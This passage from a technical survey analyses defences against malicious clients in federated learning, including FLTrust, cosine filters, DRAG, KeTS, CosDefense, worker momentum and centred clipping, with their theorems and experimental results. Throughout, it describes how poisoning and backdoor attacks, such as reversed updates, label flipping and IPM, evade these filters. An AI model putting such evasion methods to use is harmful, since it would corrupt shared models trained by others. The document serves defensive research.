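Krum, the median and the trimmed mean never compute an angle, so a reversed direction does not count against the attacker. Benjamin and colleagues' own defence does use direction. It treats two clients as agreeing if their updates match in sign on more coordinates than they differ. A client's weight is the number of clients it agrees with minus the number it disagrees with, divided by the total, or zero if that is negative. The server then takes a weighted vote on the sign of each parameter. With 2 of 5 clients malicious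 and ε = 1.3, this defence reached an F1 score of 0.82 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.81 with no attack. With equal weights for all clients, the score was 0.02.

Comparing clients in pairs becomes less informative as noise grows. In the rough model above, when the noise has the same norm as the honest mean h, the malicious vector has a cosine of −0.71 with each honest update, and two honest updates have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. When the noise is ten times larger, these cosines are −0.10 and 0.01. The malicious vector's cosine with h stays at −1 however large the noise is, so a server that knew h could reject every malicious update at any attack strength. The attacker would then have to give up exact reversal, for instance in favour of small perturbations roughly at right angles to h.

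The server does not know h, and the average of everything it receives is a poor substitute. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and ε = 10, that average is −1.2h. The five malicious updates have a cosine of 1 with this average, so a filter that kept only updates with a positive cosine would keep all five and throw out most of the honest ones.

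## Cosine similarity filters and the reference they compare with

A cosine filter computes the cosine between each client's update and a reference direction r, and keeps the client if the cosine reaches a threshold. Some defences instead give each client a weight that rises with the cosine.

A short reversed update can get past Krum, but not past a cosine check against the honest mean h. *Secure-CHG* (2026), a defence that filters updates in stages, therefore applies a cosine check before its distance-based ones. In the early rounds, its server drops every client whose update has a negative cosine with that round's consensus.

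The server does not know h, so it has to get r from one of three other sources. It can train on a small clean dataset of its own. It can use the updates of the current round, through their mean, their median or comparisons between pairs of clients. Or it can take the direction in which the model moved in earlier rounds. *FL-OA* (2026) notes that a server with trusted data no longer has to assume that most clients are honest.

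### FLTrust step by step

FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, is the standard defence based on trusted data. Before training, the service provider collects a root dataset of about 100 clean examples. For a digit-recognition task, it can pay people to label some digits. For Gboard's next-word prediction, Google had its employees type text. Each training round has four steps.

1. The clients train on their own data and send their updates. The server trains on the root dataset in the same way and obtains its own update v₀, which serves as the reference.
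2. The server gives each client a trust score, sᵢ = max(0, cos(vᵢ, v₀)). A client whose update points away from v₀ scores zero.
3. The server rescales each update to the length of v₀.
4. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and applies the result to the model.

FLTrust clients send model differences, but the cosine is the same under either sign convention if the server and clients use the same one. Suppose v₀ = (3,4), and there are two honest and two malicious clients.

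| Client | Update | Cosine with v₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (8,6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4,3) |
| Honest | (0,2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0,5) |
| Malicious, short and reversed | (−0.6,−0.8) | −1 | 0 | (−3,−4) |
| Malicious, long and oblique | (−24,32) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (−3,4) |

The weighted average is (1.47, 3.92), which has a cosine of 0.96 with v₀. Plain averaging would give (−4.15, 9.8), which has a cosine of 0.50 with v₀ and is more than twice as long as v₀.

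The rule gives a simple guarantee. A rescaled update has inner product sᵢ‖v₀‖² with the server's update, so the global update v satisfies

⟨v, v₀⟩ = ‖v₀‖² · (Σ sᵢ²) / (Σ sᵢ).

This is positive whenever at least one client has a positive score, and v is never longer than v₀. FLTrust therefore controls both quantities in the descent lemma, the inner product and the length, but only relative to v₀. How much that helps depends on the angle between v₀ and the true gradient.

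Cao and colleagues removed the parts of FLTrust one at a time and tested each version on MNIST digits, with 100 clients holding dissimilar data. The complete rule had an error rate of 5 or 6 per cent with or without an attack. Without the clipping at zero, the error was 28 per cent with no attack and at least 90 per cent under every attack. The likely cause is the division by the sum of the scores. In the example above, the unclipped scores add up to 1.04 and the global update grows to (5.77,11.5). Two more reversed clients would make the sum −0.96 and the global update (−12.5,−20.8), which points backwards.

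Without rescaling, the error stayed at 8 per cent or less except under a scaling attack, where it reached 94 per cent. In that attack, malicious clients multiply backdoored updates by a large factor. Shortening only the long updates worked almost as well as full rescaling. Training on the root data alone gave an error of 21 per cent, so the clients still contribute a great deal.

### What the theorem assumes

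Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the model can end up from the best one, for any number of malicious clients. They assume that the loss is L-smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a bowl with curvature μ. They assume that the root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from the same distribution, that gradient noise has no heavy tails, and that clients take one step per round. Write x\* for the best model. Their bound after t rounds, with high probability, is

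‖xₜ − x\*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖x₀ − x\*‖ + 12ηΔ/ρ,

where ρ = 1 − √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) − 2ηL, minus a further noise term proportional to η. Δ measures the noise in the root gradient. It shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples and grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

Neural network losses are not strongly convex and clients' data usually differ, so the theorem covers few real systems. As stated, it also cannot be correct for every step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the model barely moves, but ρ approaches a fixed positive number, so the bound still implies that the model converges to x\* at a constant rate.

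The square root in ρ is a convergence rate for exact gradient steps of size η = μ/(2L²). At this step size, 2ηL equals μ/L, which is always larger than 1 minus the square root, so ρ is negative and the bound is vacuous. For a quadratic loss with μ = L = 1, for example, ρ is at most 0.13 − 1 = −0.87.

A lemma in FLTrust's proof bounds the distance between the global update and the true gradient g by three times the error of the server's update v₀, plus 2‖g‖. Even if v₀ is perfect, the bound allows an error of 2‖g‖, which is large enough for the global update to be −g. The proof therefore never uses the positive inner product with v₀ that clipping ensures. The support for FLTrust comes from that property and from experiments.

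### Results since 2020

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20 per cent of clients malicious and a root dataset of 100 examples. The attackers knew everything, including the other clients' updates. They used four attacks: wrong labels, an attack that Fang and colleagues had optimised against Krum, another optimised against the trimmed mean and median, and an adaptive attack designed against FLTrust. The table gives error rates with no attack and under the most damaging of the four.

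| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4% | 16% | 16% | 90% |
| Krum | 10% | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 13% | 24% | 72% |
| Median | 6% | 13% | 25% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 4% | 4% | 18% | 20% |

Across the six datasets, FLTrust withstood the adaptive attack when 40 to 60 per cent of clients were malicious, using fewer than 100 root examples. On MNIST, its error stayed at 4 per cent even with 60 per cent malicious clients, more than any rule that relies on an honest majority can tolerate.

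The results depend on the root data resembling the clients' data. Cao and colleagues also drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where a 10 per cent share means a balanced root dataset:

| Attack | 10% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| Attack built against Krum | 18% | 19% | 33% | 90% |
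| Adaptive attack | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

A moderate imbalance in the root dataset does little harm unless someone attacks. At 60 per cent, a provider testing without attackers would see an error only three points higher than with balanced data, and might conclude that the root dataset was good enough. Mouri and colleagues found the same pattern on Purchase, another benchmark dataset, where a more biased root dataset lowered accuracy and made attacks more effective.

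Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, call the trust scores "brittle" when the root dataset doesn't represent all the clients. They could not reproduce FLTrust's CIFAR-10 results using its published code. Without an attack, they measured 53 per cent accuracy, compared with the 82 per cent reported in 2020. Under either of Fang and colleagues' attacks, accuracy was about 32 per cent. They suspect that the original experiments used an undisclosed starting model or preprocessing step. On wildlife photographs from three African reserves, with ten clients for each reserve, the attack against the trimmed mean cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64 to 43 per cent, and plain averaging did best in every setting they tried.

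Rassou and Gonzalez propose sorting clients into groups with similar data, running FLTrust inside each group with its own root dataset, and averaging the groups' results. Under the two attacks, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 48 and 52 per cent. Part of the gain may come from having more trusted data, since ten groups with 100 examples each use 1,000 in total. When they divided the original 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96 to 79 per cent. The method also requires the server to know which clients belong in the same group.

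Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, recorded trust scores while ten clients adapted a pre-trained image model to recognise sketches. The clients trained only the last layer, and the server kept 1,000 examples from the earlier central training as its root dataset. The malicious clients changed some labels in their data, or added a small white pattern to some pictures to plant a backdoor, and then trained honestly on that data rather than crafting their updates.

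Averaged over 50 rounds, honest clients scored between 0.38 and 0.43 and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29. No client ever scored zero, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Most of each malicious client's data was clean, so its update agreed with v₀ in most respects. With three malicious clients, FLTrust still reduced their share of the total weight from 34 to 18 per cent and the backdoor's success rate from 22 to 2 per cent. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the drop in success rate to rescaling, because it fell much further than the weight.

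With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was 4 per cent after 50 rounds and still rising. With all ten malicious, the backdoor succeeded 50 per cent of the time under FLTrust, compared with 55 per cent under plain averaging. The scores are relative weights, so if every client scores 0.25, the server gives their updates equal weight.

### Where to set the threshold

FLTrust has an implicit threshold of zero and weights the updates above it by their similarity. A filter that only accepts or rejects updates needs a more carefully chosen threshold, and the scores above leave little room for one. With honest clients averaging about 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would reject the typical honest client. A threshold of 0.1 would keep nearly all the honest clients but also admit every malicious client that Perifanis and Pavlidis observed, if the malicious clients' scores stayed near their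 average.

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, also warn that a permissive filter that checks only direction will accept a very large update that just clears the threshold. An update of length 100 with a cosine of 0.1 contributes 10 units along the reference and 99.5 units at a right angle to it. Mai and colleagues therefore recommend a loose threshold, such as zero, followed by further protection. Their server combines the surviving updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and then limits the length of the result.

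Even with a threshold of zero, the filter can remove too many honest clients. Mai and colleagues gave their server 900 images that differed from the clients' data. For handwritten characters these were letters and digits in a cursive computer font, and for CIFAR-10 they were photographs from another collection that contained no frogs. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and the other half trained on wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, with very dissimilar clients, adding the filter to the geometric median lowered accuracy from 71 to 62 per cent when no clients were malicious, and from 61 to 44 per cent when 30 per cent were. The geometric median can already cope with a malicious minority, so the filter's main effect was to remove honest updates.

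The filter worked better when the server also trained the global model a little on its own data in each round. With 30 per cent malicious clients on CIFAR-10, it then matched the unfiltered version's accuracy of about 62 per cent. However, giving too much weight to the server's data could greatly reduce accuracy. In one setting on handwritten characters, accuracy without attackers was 85 per cent unfiltered and 61 per cent filtered. With 30 per cent malicious clients, it was 83 and 36 per cent. The model had settled into a low point of the server's own loss, where the server's gradient no longer gave a useful direction, and learning stopped because the filter eventually rejected every sampled client.

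Mai and colleagues got better results from a score that takes length into account. In the sign convention used here it is

⟨vᵢ, g₀⟩ − c‖vᵢ‖²,

where g₀ is the gradient on the server's data and c is a constant. The score has the same form as the descent lemma: the progress an update makes along the gradient, minus a penalty for its squared length. The server ranks the clients by score and drops the lower half. Because it always keeps the other half, learning cannot stall for lack of updates. With 60 per cent of clients malicious and some server training, accuracy on handwritten characters was 77 per cent with this score, 38 per cent with the angle filter and 8 per cent with no filter. If 12 of 20 sampled clients are malicious and the ranking is right, the eight honest ones make up most of the half that survives. The cost appears when there are no attackers, because the server throws away half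 of the honest work.

A fixed threshold also does not adjust for how much the clients differ. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) found that honest clients with very uneven mixtures of classes may legitimately disagree with both the round's reference and the server's validation data. Its filter scores each client relative to the others in the round, but it still kept fewer honest clients as the data became more uneven. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold to the differences between clients, or putting suspicious clients on probation instead of rejecting them.

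### Why many servers have no trusted data

Providers use federated learning because they cannot collect the data, and a representative root dataset is a small sample of that data. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) rejects the assumption that the server has one, calling it unrealistic. A hundred labelled digits are easy to collect, but collecting a hundred scans that represent the patients of twenty hospitals would require the data sharing that the hospitals wanted to avoid. Google could collect typing data from its employees, but there is no reason to expect them to type like Gboard users around the world.

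Some recent defences need more data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) computes its reference from 3,000 samples by default. *FL-OA* describes an earlier system in which a third party holds the root dataset and audits the updates. The server then doesn't need to own the data, but this does not make the data representative. The root dataset must also be clean. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider tampers with the dataset, or if the provider gathers it from the internet and someone has poisoned the source.

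Cosine filters are also hard to combine with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that protect clients' privacy. Under these protocols the server learns only the sum of the updates, so it has no individual update vᵢ to compare with a reference. Cryptographers can build filters that run on hidden updates, but Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* why this takes a lot of computation. Robust rules compare and sort values, and a protocol that must not leak the outcome of a comparison has to do the worst-case amount of work every time. The paper's own system lets clients check that the server filtered correctly, but the server receives every update unencrypted.

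### References from the same round

A server that can see the clients' updates but has no data of its own can build the reference from the updates in each round. Lesaignoux and colleagues scale the updates to the same length, average them, and reject clients whose updates have a cosine similarity with the mean below a threshold. This takes one comparison per client, whereas comparing every pair of 1,000 clients would take almost half a million.

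The basic version uses a fixed threshold. A variant uses the average of the round's cosines, which adapts to the data but always rejects at least one client. With no attackers present, it can exclude up to half of the honest clients. The tests of the basic version covered six attacks, including wrong labels and small perturbations but not a plain reversal, with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious. Over three datasets it lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum.

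Reversal is the hard case for a mean. Without rescaling, a few long reversed updates are enough to turn the mean around, as when 5 of 25 clients send −10h. Scaling every update to length 1 removes that weapon but does not restore the honest direction. Suppose honest updates have an average cosine of c with the honest mean, and the m malicious clients all send the reverse of it. Along the honest direction, the n − m honest updates contribute (n − m)c and the malicious ones −m. The reference points the wrong way once

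m/n > c/(1 + c).

If all honest clients agreed perfectly, c would be 1 and the attackers would need half of the clients. At c = 0.4, about the level that Perifanis and Pavlidis measured against their server's update, they need only 29 per cent. If 10 of 25 clients are malicious and the honest updates differ from their mean in unrelated directions, the malicious updates have a cosine of about 0.75 with the reference, and a typical honest update has about −0.14. A filter with a threshold of zero then keeps all the attackers and drops most or all of the honest clients, even though they are the majority.

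Long updates have little effect on the coordinate-wise median, even without rescaling. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* uses the median as the reference for a filter that runs on each device, in a network without a central server. The device ranks the models it receives by their cosine with the median and keeps a fixed number of the closest, which requires an estimate of how many senders are malicious. To be included in the average, a model must also pass either a distance check or a check against the sender's past behaviour. The experiments used similar data on all devices, with at most two malicious neighbours out of eight. A larger minority can change the median's direction. In Xie and colleagues' test with 12 of 25 clients sending −0.1h, a filter that compared clients with the median would have scored the attackers higher.

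Pairwise comparison avoids a single reference, but the server still has to decide whether similar updates suggest honesty or collusion. The clustering rule that Li and colleagues tested keeps the larger of two groups, so it treats similarity as a sign of honesty. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer cite two defences that treat it as a sign of collusion, FoolsGold and CONTRA. Both limit the influence of clients that send similar updates, so they also penalise honest clients with similar data.

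Their own method, FL-Defender, compares only the gradients of the network's last layer, where the effect of changed labels is clearest. It describes each client by the angles between its gradient and those of all the other clients, and lowers the weight of clients whose description lies far from the centre. They designed it for backdoors and attacks on particular classes, and assume that at most 20 per cent of clients are malicious.

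All of these references also depend on which clients take part in the round. In Mai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the server sampled 20 of 1,000 clients each time. If 30 per cent of the population is malicious, attackers outnumber honest clients in about one round in sixty, or some 25 of the 1,500 rounds. At 40 per cent, this happens in about one round in eight. The mean, the median and the larger cluster can then all reflect the attackers' updates, and the filter removes the honest minority. For this reason, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) sets the number of malicious clients that the aggregation rule must tolerate within a sample, instead of relying on their share of the population. With 40 per cent of the population malicious, sampling 100 clients per round would reduce malicious majorities to about 1 per cent of rounds, but five times as many devices would have to train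 and upload an update.

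## Estimating the honest direction from past global updates

A server without trusted data can also take its reference direction from earlier rounds. Malicious clients can change the direction of a mean or median of the current round's updates, but not a reference that the server fixed before the round began. Obtaining this reference takes almost no extra work, because the server already has its past global updates.

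### Why the past should point the right way

The argument for using past global updates is that the gradient changes slowly from round to round, most of the clients behind those updates were honest, and averaging over rounds removes noise.

The gradient changes slowly because steps are small. If the loss is L-smooth, a step of size η along v changes the gradient by at most Lη‖v‖. Suppose Lη = 0.1 and v is as long as the gradient g. The new gradient then differs from g by at most a tenth of g's length, so the cosine between them is at least √(1 − 0.01), or 0.995. But after ten such rounds the change can be as long as g itself, and after more rounds the bound allows any direction.

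Wu, Liu and Xue (2022), in *Global Update Guided Federated Learning*, use this premise in a setting without attackers. Each client adds a term to its loss that rewards a high cosine between its own update and the last global update. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.1 per cent with uneven classes, compared with 69.2 for FedAvg, and 63.8 per cent with very uneven classes, compared with 61.6. They argue that the last global update resembles the current one mainly early in training and is less informative near convergence, so they designed the extra term to lose weight as the clients' steps shrink.

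The premise about honest contributors is partly circular, because a past global update is only as reliable as the aggregation rule that produced it. If attackers steered the update in round 10, the reference for round 11 points in the direction they chose. The server also has no past update to use as a reference in the first round.

Averaging over rounds helps because the noise differs from round to round while the gradient g stays roughly the same. Suppose 20 honest clients each send g plus independent noise ten times as long as g. The honest mean of one round then has a cosine of 0.41 with g. A running average that gives the newest round a weight of 0.1 cuts the noise variance by a factor of 19, which raises the cosine to 0.89 if g barely moves. A typical honest update has a cosine of about 0.09 with this running average, and the reversed honest mean −h has a cosine of about −0.36, so a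 filter with a threshold of zero would separate them.

### What the server can remember

The most direct choice is the last global update. *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) scales it to length 1 and looks for the closest vector that has a positive inner product with every participating client's update. Wang, Liu and Thuerey argue that this steadies training when the server samples an unrepresentative group of clients. Their aim is fairness between honest clients, and a single attacker could defeat the method by sending −h, where h is the mean of the honest updates. Any vector that has a positive inner product with every honest update also has one with h, so its inner product with −h is negative and no vector can meet all the conditions.

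A running average remembers more than one round. The method in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, called DRAG, uses

r(t) = (1 − α) r(t−1) + α Δ(t−1),

where Δ(t−1) is the last global update and α is between 0 and 1. A global update from k rounds ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹. With α near 1, the reference is almost the last global update, and with α near 0 it changes slowly. For the first round, DRAG uses the plain average of the clients' updates, which one malicious client can set to any vector.

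DRAG does not reject anyone. Each client computes λ = c(1 − cos(vᵢ, r)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and replaces its update by

(1 − λ)vᵢ + λ(‖vᵢ‖/‖r‖) r.

With r = (3,4), c = 0.5 and an update of (−4,3), the cosine between the update and r is 0 and λ is 0.5. The client sends (−0.5,3.5), whose cosine with r is 0.71.

DRAG is designed for honest clients with different data, and an attacker can skip its correction. In BR-DRAG, the same paper's version for settings with attackers, the server makes the correction. BR-DRAG computes the reference r from a trusted root dataset instead of past global updates, and rescales each update to the length of r, as FLTrust does.

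A short calculation shows how much then depends on r. If an update has cosine x with r, the corrected update's inner product with r is

‖r‖² · [x + c(1 − x)²].

For c of at least ¼, this is never negative, whatever the client sent. That is a strong guarantee when r is trusted, and it helps explain why BR-DRAG's convergence theorem allows any share of malicious clients. The same formula with a historical r would guarantee only that the model keeps moving the way it moved before.

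The server can instead compare each client with its own past updates. In *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025), every client starts with a trust score of 1. In each round the server computes the cosine between the client's update and its previous one. If the cosine is negative, the score drops to zero. Otherwise the server deducts a penalty that grows with the change in direction and length, and then separates high scores from low ones. The idea is that an honest client keeps pulling the model towards its own data, even when those data are unusual, while an attacker who solves a new optimisation problem every round changes direction erratically.

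An attacker who repeats the same manipulation can look more consistent than an honest client. Suppose the noise in each honest update is as long as the honest mean and is independent from round to round. An honest client's successive updates then have a cosine of about 0.5. Attackers who send the reversed mean of 20 honest clients have averaged out most of the noise, so their successive updates have a cosine of about 0.95. Gangwal and colleagues tested six attacks whose updates are erratic and propose an extension for consistent attacks such as sign flipping.

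The fourth thing a server can use is the global model itself. *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) proposes CosDefense, which computes the cosine between the last layer of each client's update and the last layer of the global model's weights. Because the weights are a position rather than an update, this cosine shows whether the client's update would lengthen or shorten the weight vector. CosDefense removes clients whose cosine is unusually high, whereas the other filters remove those whose cosine is low.

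The choice came from observing that, with 30 per cent of clients malicious, the average cosine rose sharply when IPM started at round 200. But reversing an update reverses the sign of its cosine with the weights, so the test catches IPM only while honest updates have a negative cosine. If their cosine is positive, the attackers get the lowest scores and pass.

In the experiments, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. On MNIST, Krum and a median with clipping collapsed once 30 per cent of clients were malicious, while CosDefense remained accurate up to 40 per cent, the highest share tested. On CIFAR-10, every method lost a lot of accuracy when the attack began, and only CosDefense later exceeded its pre-attack accuracy.

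### A limit on rules that ignore who sent what

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove a limit that applies to most of these methods. They call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the clients' labels differently in every round doesn't change its output. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property.

Let δ be the malicious share of the n clients and σ² the variance of an honest gradient. For every permutation-invariant algorithm, there is a strongly convex loss with curvature μ on which the expected excess loss, compared with the best model, is at least of order

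δσ²/μ

after t rounds. The theorem requires δn to be at least 4(1 + log t). More rounds do not remove the error.

The proof constructs two training problems that look identical to the server. Each has 250 clients, up to 60 of them malicious, and a model with one parameter x. In the first problem, every client is honest and sends x − 5 with probability 0.04 and x otherwise. The true gradient is x − 0.2, so the best model is x = 0.2.

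In the second problem, the honest clients always send x, and the best model is x = 0. In each round, the malicious clients draw a number, about ten, from the first problem's distribution of outlier counts, and that many of them send x − 5. More than 60 outliers in a round is so unlikely that there are practically always enough malicious clients.

The server receives the same mixture of values in both problems, so trusting the outliers gives the wrong answer in the second and discarding them gives the wrong answer in the first. The best compromise is x = 0.1, with an excess loss of 0.005 in each problem. The general proof sets the probability of an outlier to δ/6 and the outlier's size to σ divided by the square root of that probability, which gives the bound above.

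Knowing which client sent each outlier would distinguish the two problems. In the first, each client sends about 4 outliers in 100 rounds. In the second, if the malicious clients take turns, each of the 60 malicious clients sends about 17 and the other 190 clients send none.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe the result as a failure of methods that ignore history, but using history is not always enough to avoid it. A rule that remembers only past global updates is still permutation-invariant. The first global update does not depend on which client sent which update. The second depends only on the first and on another unlabelled set of updates, so it does not depend on the client labels either, and the same holds for every later round. This remains true if the server averages the global updates.

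| What the method remembers | Example | Uses the clients' identities? | Does the lower bound apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Median, Krum | No | Yes |
| Last global update | Centred clipping of plain gradients | No | Yes |
| Running average of global updates | DRAG's reference | No | Yes |
| Global model's weights | CosDefense | No | Yes |
| Each client's previous update | KeTS | Yes | No |
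| Running average of each client's gradients | Worker momentum | Yes | No |

The last column concerns only this theorem. The bound does not apply to KeTS, but that does not prove that KeTS converges. The bound also does not apply to a server with trusted data, because the server could eventually tell from its own samples whether the outliers in the example are real.

The bound is also a weaker result than the divergence described in the paper's abstract. It puts a lower limit on the loss, which is small if the noise is small or few clients are malicious, and is 0.005 in the example. Because the bound is a worst case over losses and noise distributions, it shows that no choice of α, threshold or clipping radius can remove the error in general, but not that a historical reference fails on a particular task.

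### Worker momentum

The remedy in the 2021 paper is to give each client a memory. An honest client sends

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) gᵢ(t) + β mᵢ(t−1)

in place of its latest gradient gᵢ(t), with β often 0.9 or 0.99. The server feeds these averages to a robust aggregation rule. It does not have to store anything for each client, because the clients keep their own averages.

A momentum average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. If the model moves slowly, the noise in an honest client's message shrinks to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) of its former length, which is 23 per cent for β = 0.9 and 7 per cent for β = 0.99. The reduction takes time. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the squared distance between two honest averages by

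2σ²(1 − β + βᵗ⁻¹).

With β = 0.99, the bracket is still 0.38 after 100 rounds and falls below 0.02 only after about 460.

Reducing the noise makes attacks harder. In the rough model of Krum with 11 of 25 clients malicious, an IPM attack of some strength succeeds once the noise is about 0.3 times as long as the honest mean. With momentum, the noise in the raw gradients would have to be about 1.3 times as long as the honest mean for β = 0.9, and 4.3 times for β = 0.99.

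With β = 0.99, the two previously indistinguishable problems can be told apart. Measured relative to x, all 250 averages in the first problem lie near −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In the second problem, the averages of 190 clients are exactly 0, and that of any malicious client that has been sending its share of outliers is near −0.8. The attackers can send some other vector, but the honest messages are now so close together that a malicious one must either stay near them and do little harm, or stand out.

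A long memory also makes the average out of date, since it includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. The convergence proof limits this by setting 1 − β to 8Lη, where η is the step size, so smaller steps allow a longer memory. With this setting, the gradient changes by at most about an eighth of the length of a typical global update over the 1/(1 − β) rounds that the average covers.

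The theorem works with any aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages and c is a constant. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order

√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T),

which goes to zero, unlike the floor for permutation-invariant rules. Attackers still slow training down. With 25 clients and 5 malicious, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the same guarantee needs about six times as many rounds, leaving constants aside.

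### Centred clipping

Most familiar rules do not satisfy the condition on the error, even when no client is malicious. The median, Krum and the geometric median all return a typical update, but the mean may depend on rare ones. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 16 honest clients and a batch size of one, making each digit class half as common as the one before. With each of the three rules, the model learned only the two most common classes and so reached 75 per cent accuracy, their share of the data.

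Centred clipping keeps every update and limits how far each one can pull. Starting from a centre v, which by default is the previous global update, the server computes

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

If a message is within distance τ of the centre, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the server shortens the message's difference from the centre to length τ. The server can repeat the step with v_new as the centre, but by default it runs the step once.

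Suppose the last global update, which the server uses as the centre, was (3,4), and the clipping threshold τ is 2. Three honest clients send (4,4), (3,5) and (2,3), and an attacker sends (−30,−40). The honest updates differ from the centre by (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1), all shorter than 2, so the server leaves them unchanged. The attacker's difference is (−33,−44), with length 55, which the server shortens to (−1.2,−1.6). The four differences add up to (−1.2,−1.6), and adding a quarter of that to the centre gives a new global update of (2.7,3.6). This is 10 per cent shorter than the honest mean of (3,4) and has the same direction. The plain average of the four updates is (−5.25,−7), which has the opposite direction.

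No client can move the result by more than τ/n, and all clients together can move it by at most τ. The rule therefore limits the result's distance from past global updates, while a cosine filter limits the angle to them. If the centre is far from the honest mean, the server clips honest clients as well. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) later presented an attack that exploits the clients' knowledge of the centre.

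The choice of τ balances two errors. A small radius clips honest updates and biases the result, while a large one gives attackers more room. For a malicious share δ of up to 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l steps the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7δ)ˡ · E‖v₀ − h‖² + 4000δρ²,

where v₀ is the starting point and h is the honest mean. Repeated clipping thus removes the effect of a bad start. One step is enough if

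E‖v₀ − h‖² ≤ ρ²,

that is, if the previous global update is about as close to the current honest mean as two honest messages are to each other. This condition puts the case for history into a single inequality.

Worker momentum makes the inequality more plausible. The honest mean moves each round by only 1 − β times the gap between the new mean gradient and the previous honest mean, so a global update that was close to the honest mean last round is still close now.

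The constants in the proof make the theorem's guarantee weaker than it appears. For a good starting point, the proof bounds the squared error after one step by 30δρ². Meeting the same condition in the next round requires an error below ρ², so δ must be below 1/30. At δ = 0.1 the bound is 3ρ², which exceeds this limit. The clipping radius in the proof is then about ten times ρ, so the server would clip only very distant messages.

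The proof for a single step also assumes that the starting point is independent of the current honest messages. Worker momentum violates this assumption, because each message consists largely of the worker's previous one, which went into the last global update. According to the paper, better constants and a simpler analysis should be possible. The current theory explains why the method is reasonable but gives no usable guarantee at the shares of malicious workers used in the experiments.

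### The CIFAR-10 tests

Those tests trained ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 100 passes through the data and batches of 32 images. Eleven clients were malicious in the IPM test, which used ε = 0.1. Five were malicious in the tests of the other attacks, which used reversed signs, wrong labels or small shifts hidden within the honest noise. But the paper's appendix gives 11 malicious clients for every attack. It also lists a strength of about 1.06 standard deviations for the small shifts, which matches the formula's value for 11 attackers, while the value for 5 would be about 0.25.

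Karimireddy and colleagues compared the median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping, each with momentum β at 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Momentum generally helped every rule, and larger β made training steadier. Centred clipping with momentum was best in almost all the tests, and under IPM and the small shifts it came close to training without attackers. Without momentum, all the rules, including centred clipping with its historical centre, lost a good deal of accuracy under the small shifts, as the lower bound would suggest.

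It is harder to tell how much the clipping contributed. At ε = 0.1 with 11 of 25 clients malicious, the plain average is still 0.52h, which points in the right direction at about half the length. The clipping radius was 100, and if all the messages were within that distance of the centre, centred clipping gave the same result as the plain average. The curves show the plain average only without attackers. Accuracy also hardly changed when the radius went from 0.1 to 1,000, and at 1,000 the server probably clips nothing. In Li and colleagues' IPM tests, centred clipping did about as well or as badly as the plain average.

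Another experiment compared centred clipping with Safeguard, an earlier method that tracks each client over time and excludes suspects starting the round after they misbehave. Four of the ten clients sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, beginning in round 1 or round 2,000. One round of these updates ruined the model under Safeguard, while centred clipping withstood them even without momentum. A client's record cannot protect the server from that client's first attack, so a defence based on records also needs to limit the length of each update.

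### When the malicious clients change

Per-client memory helps only if the same clients stay malicious. If the attacker can corrupt a different group each round, all clients' records look alike, and the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, study clients that switch between honest and malicious behaviour. A client that turns honest still sends an average that includes its earlier malicious gradients. After 50 rounds, those gradients keep 61 per cent of their weight with a momentum parameter of β = 0.99, but less than 1 per cent with β = 0.9. An attacker who knows β can time the switches so that all the clients' averages drift at once, using only on the order of √T of the T rounds.

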